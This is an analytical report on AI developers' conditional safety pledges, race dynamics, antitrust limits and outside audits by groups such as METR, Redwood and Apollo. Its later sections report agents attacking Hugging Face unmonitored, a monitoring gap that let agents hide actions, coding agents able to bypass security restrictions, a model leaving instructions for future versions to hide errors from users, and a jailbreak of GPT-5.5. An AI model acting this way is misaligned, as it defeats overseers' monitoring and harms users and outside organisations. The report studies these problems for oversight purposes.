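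False alarms make restraint even harder to sustain. If there is a 20% chance that one developer wrongly accuses the other and both then release, holding back has an average payoff of only 2.6 (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1). With the original prize of 4, *p* must be at least 0.47 instead of 0.33.

The value of *p* depends on what the developers have promised. Everyone can see a public release within hours, but a rival may not learn about a training run or a model's internal use for months. A conditional promise about releases is therefore much easier to sustain than one about training. A rival also has to catch a breach early, because if it responds after its customers have left, it has already lost most of what it was trying to protect.

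OpenAI's clause is a mild form of retaliation, because the company promises to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to. This limits how far standards can fall, but it also reduces the penalty for being the first to act carelessly.

Another weakness of conditional promises is that they do not get cooperation started. If each developer expects the other to release, neither gains by holding back alone, and both can release everything without breaking their promises. One of them has to hold back first, without a guarantee that the other will follow.

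### Disclosing capabilities and disclosing safeguards

The game suggests that developers should learn as much as possible about each other, but some models of technology races suggest the opposite. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down but makes a disaster less likely if that team wins. In their model, the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

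An example with two teams shows why. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, which also ranges from 0 to 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

If neither team knows how capable either of them is, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can be only as high as its lead, because at any higher level the other team could overtake it. A leader at 0.7 facing a rival at 0.6 chooses a safety level of about 0.1, for a 90% risk. If the rival is at 0.1, the leader can choose 0.6, for a 40% risk. The average lead is 1/3, so the average risk is 67%.

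Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and also found that better information about a rival's capabilities can increase the danger. These models are stylised, and real developers care about more than winning. But the logic fits Anthropic's appendix, where the company promises the most caution when it knows it is well ahead.

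The race models deal with what developers know about each other's capabilities, whereas a developer making a conditional promise mainly needs to know about its rivals' safeguards. A company can disclose one without the other. An outside evaluator could confirm that a company monitors its internal models and has kept a promised delay, without revealing how strong those models are. A rival can learn from benchmark scores how close the race is, but almost nothing about whether the other company is being careful.

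A model's safeguards cannot always be judged separately from its capabilities. A safeguard that is adequate for a weak model may be useless for a strong one, so an evaluator has to know what the model can do, even if rivals do not. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, its Risk Report must describe how both its capabilities and its safeguards compare with theirs.

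### What rivals copied

Developers borrowed from each other's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to its framework that its Capability and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for dangerous abilities. Competitor clauses also spread quickly. Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024, Google had one by February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April.

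The February 2025 deadline in the Seoul commitments probably had more influence on when so many companies published. Borrowing explains why the documents look alike, but a company that only wanted to meet the deadline could easily have copied the format, so a familiar structure is weak evidence that it intended to follow the rules.

Williams and Freund feared that rivals would weaken their commitments after Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, and some evidence supports this. The best evidence is that xAI removed its numeric limits four months later, but California's law had by then made those limits binding, which gave xAI a separate reason to drop them. By December, no general retreat could be traced to Anthropic, and OpenAI still had the automatic halt in its Preparedness Framework.

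Williams and Freund also hoped that other developers would adopt Risk Reports, but there is little sign of this so far. One possible reason is that, as they note, Californian and European rules already require companies to give officials much of the same information, so a rival can meet its legal duties without publishing it.

### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes a plan in three escalating steps. In the first, companies would give independent evaluators ongoing access to their internal systems, much like an employee's. In the later steps, companies would coordinate with each other, and so would governments.

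Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and pledged to match that commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI.

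This is the clearest case of one developer matching another's restraint. Anthropic acted first and set no conditions, and OpenAI let in its first embedded assessors two months later, though it gave them narrow access. Embedding evaluators was also a good choice of measure, because it is one of the few ways to find out about training and internal use. But it is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so OpenAI's response is only weak evidence that it would match a more demanding commitment.

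The two companies also shared reasons to act, since agents from both had recently hacked outside organisations and regulators were asking questions. OpenAI had already paused some training before Amodei's essay appeared, so it would probably have tightened its controls anyway. Imitation better explains why both chose embedded evaluators than why both were willing to act.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. His objection to coordination is reasonable if the largest developers write rules that suit themselves. But making each company responsible for its own products does not address the problem in the game, because a company that waits alone still loses customers.

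Meta nevertheless signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September, along with SpaceX, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Zuckerberg may see no contradiction, since each company hires its own auditor. Still, the government got Meta to accept common deadlines, which its rivals had not managed on their own.

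### A delay and a reply

Anthropic took a more expensive step when it delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives safety and security concerns as the reason. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and that it had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

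According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic lost by delaying. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer version of the same report, notes that Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day. The company also joined a major stock index and received a favourable broker's rating that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. But investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster. If a developer loses little by waiting alone, its delay reveals less about its motives and is easier for a rival to match.

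Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with an essay of their own. They proposed a flexible limit, with levels, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate reliable protection against the risks of each level before moving up to it. The proposal covered the whole industry and did not match Anthropic's delay.

OpenAI also promised to publish regular results for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a rough indicator of the model's intelligence. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. The race models give another reason for caution, because publishing the results lets every competitor see how close it is to the leader. A limit on intelligence requires some measure of it, but developers could support such a limit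 with less risk by giving the results to a regulator or an evaluator instead.

Amodei asked Congress for rules that would apply to every frontier developer. For the first 14 days after training a model, a company could not use it for research aimed at increasing capabilities. It would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one, with limited exceptions for safety work. A regulator could extend that period. These waits restrict internal use, where breaches are hard to see, so enforcing them would depend heavily on embedded evaluators.

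AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) relays an Axios report that leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to protect themselves. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Nvidia could receive fewer chip orders if developers released fewer new models.

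The major AI companies gathered in London on 4 December as the Ditchley Foundation published principles for developing AI responsibly, according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026).

### The planned standards body

To match each other's safeguards, developers need an agreed way to compare them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create one through a new organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

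Google, OpenAI and Anthropic initially wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The White House drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed new rules, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

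SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify what companies must do to fulfil their existing safety commitments, and this could be its most useful task. OpenAI's clause depends on what counts as "comparable" safeguards, and Anthropic's on what counts as a "strong argument". Each company now interprets its own terms, so two developers could each honestly believe that the other had fallen short first.

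SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. But FINRA works under a government agency, and brokers cannot simply decline to join. SAFA's founders had not settled its membership rules, and they did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models at first. A standard that binds only the three companies that wrote it would make their promises to each other easier to check, but it would not constrain a rival that stays outside. Some people in the industry worry instead that SAFA will become a barrier to smaller competitors.

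### Antitrust limits

The two-developer game also describes a cartel. Companies that agree to restrict output can all earn more than if they competed, but each is tempted to cheat, and the agreement lasts only if they can detect cheating. Antitrust law forbids such agreements because they make customers pay more. Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow AI development could count as restricting output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, and that existing exceptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

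This risk has already led to a lawsuit, reported nine days after Amodei's September essay. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the suit, which accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. Publicly agreeing with an essay is different from making an agreement with other companies, but defending against such a claim is expensive even if it fails.

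AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Such suspicion has some basis, since developers could save billions of dollars by training fewer models, and a slowdown could protect their profits as well as the public.

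Officials were more open to narrower cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy in which the FTC and the Justice Department accepted that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks. By analogy, AI developers could probably share information about incidents, model weaknesses and defences. Discussing release dates, training budgets or model capabilities is much riskier. A company may delay its own models whenever it likes, but agreeing with competitors to do so could be illegal.

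The legal risks of sharing information largely match the risks in the race models. Sharing information about safeguards is safer under antitrust law and also helps sustain a conditional promise. Sharing information about capabilities and release plans is legally dangerous and may make a race worse. The main conflict is over timing, because developers would need to discuss release dates to agree on a joint delay.

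Published competitor clauses are one way around this, because each company announces its own rule and then decides alone. A company can also respond to a rival's restraint without saying so. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI or another rival caught up, without announcing it, because of the legal risk. But OpenAI could not have told whether Anthropic was deliberately holding a model back or did not have one ready. Both companies released new models that autumn.

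Government guidance would help only partly, because private parties could still sue. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid most of the problem, since companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement. This is a good reason for Amodei to have turned to Congress in November, whatever one thinks of his rules.

### Developers outside the arrangement

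An American law or standards body would still not cover developers in other countries. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model with open weights in December 2025. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the model's system card did not mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, and the article said the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But it warned that the apparent negligence would strengthen the argument for American companies to cut corners too.

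That argument should not have been enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, which applies only if the other model has reached the High threshold. But open weights make a breach easier to confirm, because OpenAI could download the model and test it. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, if a Chinese developer were about to build a highly capable model and could not make a strong argument for its safety, the duty to match careful competitors would not apply, however careful the American companies were.

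A condition that covers every competitor becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are is 73% with three rivals and 59% with five. A rule that required Anthropic to match most of its close competitors, or the largest of them, would be less fragile but would leave Anthropic more exposed to a careless rival.

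An outsider matters less the further behind it is. If the nearest careless developer trails by six months, the leaders can all wait six weeks, or even the 90 days that Amodei proposed, and still be ahead. An indefinite pause would eventually give up that lead. The argument that foreign rivals make restraint pointless is therefore much weaker against short delays than against long ones. Leads can shrink suddenly if a rival steals a model's weights or trains its own model on the leader's answers, so better security would let careful developers wait longer.

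## What outside reviewers have found

Most of the disputes so far have each concerned one release by one company. Outsiders have also compared many developers at once, and a few have tested unreleased models inside the companies. Some of their studies measure what a developer promises, while others measure what it has disclosed or done. A developer can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

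### What twelve frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed what twelve companies promise in their safety frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria based on established practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published the passages and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can see how each score was reached.

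Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI companies have not had decades to develop their practices as airlines have. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice already in place at any of the twelve on each criterion.

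This combined score can be higher than any real company's. For example, on two equally weighted criteria, one company might score 75% and 0%, and another 25% and 50%. Each averages 37.5%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 62.5%.

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company has an executive dedicated to managing risk. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework describes a similar position in detail, presumably the Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 each got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it properly. The median was 0%. Another developer could reach 75% by creating such a post and writing down what it involves. The score does not measure how independent that person is in practice. Anthropic's officer, for example, helps both change the policy and approve the reports written under it.

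The companies could gain most from copying each other on governance, where the median score was 20% and the best existing practices together would score 75%. The potential gain was smallest on risk analysis, where even the best practices reached 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps like a pause. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks might be better suited to helping companies improve their own work than to holding them accountable.

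The study dates from 2025, before Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and xAI removed its numeric limits. New scores might not be lower for every company, since Anthropic also added regular Risk Reports and OpenAI published a second framework. The scores measure only the text of the promises, so a careful company with a short policy could score lower than a careless company with a long policy.

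### Public evidence on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their commitments. Fifteen had signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company had a bug bounty, and searched for documents published by the end of 2024. They counted only evidence that the company itself had released, so a newspaper report of a breach or praise from an outsider could not change its score.

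The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple did worst, with 13%.

Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to six of the seven companies in the first group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Their higher scores may not reflect greater commitment. Those six companies also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and most had more products to write about than the later signatories. Apple had only about five months between signing and the researchers' cutoff date. The groups had also agreed to slightly different terms. The September 2023 version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, not only those ahead of the whole market, so it could give a company well behind the leaders duties that the July version would not.

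The sixteen companies did worst on the pledge to protect unreleased model weights, with an average score of 17%. The pledge had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero. The other five were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The eleven companies may still have protected their weights despite that result. Some of them did little model development, and a company may have security reasons for not publishing how it catches insiders. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof of what they did. If 12 of the 16 had a sound programme for detecting insider threats but only 4 of those 12 wrote about it publicly, the score for that indicator would be 25%, although 75% of the companies had kept the promise.

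The researchers acknowledged this problem but thought that companies could probably disclose somewhat more without harming their finances, reputation or security. They suggested that future signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they had done about each part of it. Such reports would also help show whether a company changed its behaviour because of the pledge or was already doing the same things, which readers cannot tell from the scores.

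### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what nine companies promised in their frameworks, what they disclosed, and some of what they did, such as the dangerous-capability tests they ran and how they responded to major incidents. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts then graded each company. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for three of the six categories.

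| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D- | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

OpenAI had slipped from C+ in the previous edition, while Meta had risen from D and xAI had fallen from D. The reviewers also criticised the leading companies for retreating from their commitments, writing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally. This is certainly true of Anthropic but less clearly true of OpenAI, which has kept its automatic halt for Critical models, although its competitor clause makes its requirements easier to relax.

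Each reviewer chose how much weight to give the indicators. This matters little for first place, because Anthropic led five of the six categories and OpenAI narrowly led the other, but it matters much more lower in the ranking. xAI finished behind Z.ai overall, although its grades were at least as good in every category except current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and military use. A reader interested only in safety frameworks would probably rank xAI higher, particularly since Z.ai has not published one.

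Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey about practices they might not have made public. The institute had to judge the other companies on public evidence alone. It also counted participation in the survey as an indicator, so a company that didn't respond could lose marks both for not participating and for practices it hadn't made public.

The panel included the head of Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can check whether this affected OpenAI's grade. It averages seven reviewers' marks, so if one of them graded OpenAI a full letter too harshly, the company's score would fall by about 0.14 points, which is less than its 0.27-point lead over Google DeepMind.

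Fame can affect all of these comparisons. A well-known company usually publishes more, which helps it in a study of disclosure, but it also attracts more journalists and watchdogs looking for broken promises. The best-documented disputes of 2025 and 2026 involve Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Fewer reported violations by Mistral or DeepSeek don't show that either was more reliable, especially when it had promised less.

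The index also stopped collecting evidence a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is a good summary of what outsiders could see in early June 2026, but they could not see most of what was happening inside the companies.

### METR's report on four companies

OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of its early models going back to GPT-4. Testers who see a model shortly before release often have little time, and the developer may change its safeguards after they finish. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly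 test the final version.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, rather than testing one model before release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored them.

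METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but could not have made it very hard to shut down, though it expected that to change within months. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was not monitoring them. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so this was not quite what METR had described, but the attack supports METR's view that agents could act against a company's wishes without anyone noticing at first.

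This report is the closest of the comparative studies to measuring what developers actually do. None of the four companies could veto its publication, and METR considered this a significant improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit certain reports for approval. The companies still had considerable influence:

- Each could leave at any time before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part.
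- Each could remove or anonymise private information about itself. METR told readers about this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was hard to defend and not very relevant.

METR disclosed that it depends on good relations with the companies. That disclosure is reassuring, and METR stood by its conclusions. But readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked the findings. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so an operator choosing between OpenAI and Google would learn more about the general level of danger than about which company was more careful.

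### Two visits to OpenAI

In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked there from 21 July to 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers used devices that could not leave the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

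METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and use all of a person's permissions. OpenAI had presumably not known about either problem, so the visit was useful even if the public learned little about it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws in its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

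Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they originally had two days on site and eventually spent six. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. In an investigation this large, a lack of time and staff can limit what reviewers find as much as restricted access can.

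### The embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced longer assessments involving four organisations, each with its own task and conditions. OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Task | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models might secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they can interview |
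| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor training and correct bad behaviour | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

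OpenAI chose sensible subjects for Apollo's review. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo will examine four claims about such behaviour: that training did not encourage it, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

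The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If OpenAI's monitors catch only half of all attempts and a model makes three, there is a one in eight chance that they will miss all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A record of no detected attempts is therefore good evidence only if Apollo can also show that the monitors work.

Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect what readers can conclude. It cannot publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

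In a disagreement, Apollo's main remedy is therefore to warn readers publicly that evidence is missing, though it may not be able to show them that evidence. This is still better than the summer arrangement, under which METR and Redwood could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted. It should also discourage trivial redactions, because each one could lead to an embarrassing passage in the published report.

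OpenAI can do more to shape the findings before Apollo writes them. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that access is limited to agreed models and periods. Apollo can propose people to interview, but OpenAI decides. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessor's team. Mother Jones has its own quarrel with OpenAI, because its parent organisation has sued the company, but most of these restrictions come from what OpenAI and the assessors have published.

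An approved list of interviewees is a poor way for OpenAI to protect its trade secrets, because it also lets the company keep assessors away from an employee who disagrees with management. OpenAI has some reason for caution, since companies worry that an assessor's staff could carry secrets to a rival. But a confidentiality agreement, or a waiting period before an assessor could work for another developer, would protect the secrets without giving OpenAI so much control over the evidence.

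Recent dismissals at OpenAI could reasonably make employees hesitate to tell an assessor something uncomfortable, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, and the alleged breach concerned what they had shared during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this needed negotiating, since Sam Altman had already promised access like an employee's.

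It is less clear how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest. The most obvious possible conflict involves Goodfire, which OpenAI considered buying for more than $5 billion, according to The Information. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good independently. That counts in its favour, but its work for OpenAI is more like technical consulting than an audit. Its findings are probably best treated as research, and Apollo and METR are probably better sources of independent judgements.

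None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI is following its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out, and this is the biggest gap in their coverage. An assessor could find a model well behaved without discovering that OpenAI had skipped a required review, and finding serious misbehaviour would not prove that OpenAI had departed from its framework. Transluce's planned second visit, for about eight weeks in early 2027, may come closest to filling the gap, because OpenAI and Transluce intend it to include information on how test results influence release decisions.

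### Anthropic's access for METR

The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic has given METR's researchers the same level of access as employees. METR's report on early 2026 also used findings from an earlier exercise at Anthropic, in which embedded researchers tested the company's defences. An Anthropic employee initiated that collaboration.

METR could therefore investigate more freely at Anthropic than under OpenAI's November terms, but the public has not necessarily seen more. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to take much of METR's October assessment on trust.

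Anthropic has clearer rules on conflicts of interest than OpenAI, though they cover only outside reviews of its Risk Reports. OpenAI could hold its own assessors to the same bans on financial stakes and close personal ties without revealing anything confidential.

### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases. In an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which thezvi quotes in part, he argued that people needed to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture.

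Robinson complained that OpenAI still worked like a start-up, releasing a product, seeing what went wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. The company calls this approach iterative deployment. He thought it had worked well for chatbots but was too dangerous for agents that can hack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his view that the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

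Robinson wanted developers to operate more like airports or nuclear power stations, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box, an error that other checks should catch before anyone is hurt. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping planes or reactors safe. He also thought AI needed new science, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable model will behave well when people are not watching.

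Robinson told his radio interviewer that the government could make this kind of redundancy an expectation. Thezvi was more pessimistic about rules, concluding that without a strong safety culture "there is no hope", because people determined to get around a rule will always find a way. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives this view some support, because OpenAI had a written rule and adopted a narrower reading of it when its safeguards may have fallen short. Still, outsiders could identify the problem and argue about it only because the rule existed.

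OpenAI responded that it was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage", and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI also pointed to its growing work with outside evaluators and faster monitoring during training. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra supports part of this reply. But several of its pauses followed incidents, the pattern Robinson was criticising. The reply also does not address the lack of people with experience in other dangerous industries.

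Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was more receptive. He called the main criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices which had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a great success because releasing models had taught the industry that going much further might be too dangerous. Miles Brundage, who regretted helping to popularise the term, distinguished between learning from real use and releasing a product with flaws the company already knows about. An outside assessor could check for known flaws by comparing the problems listed in internal reviews with those still present at launch, if the developer gave it access to both.
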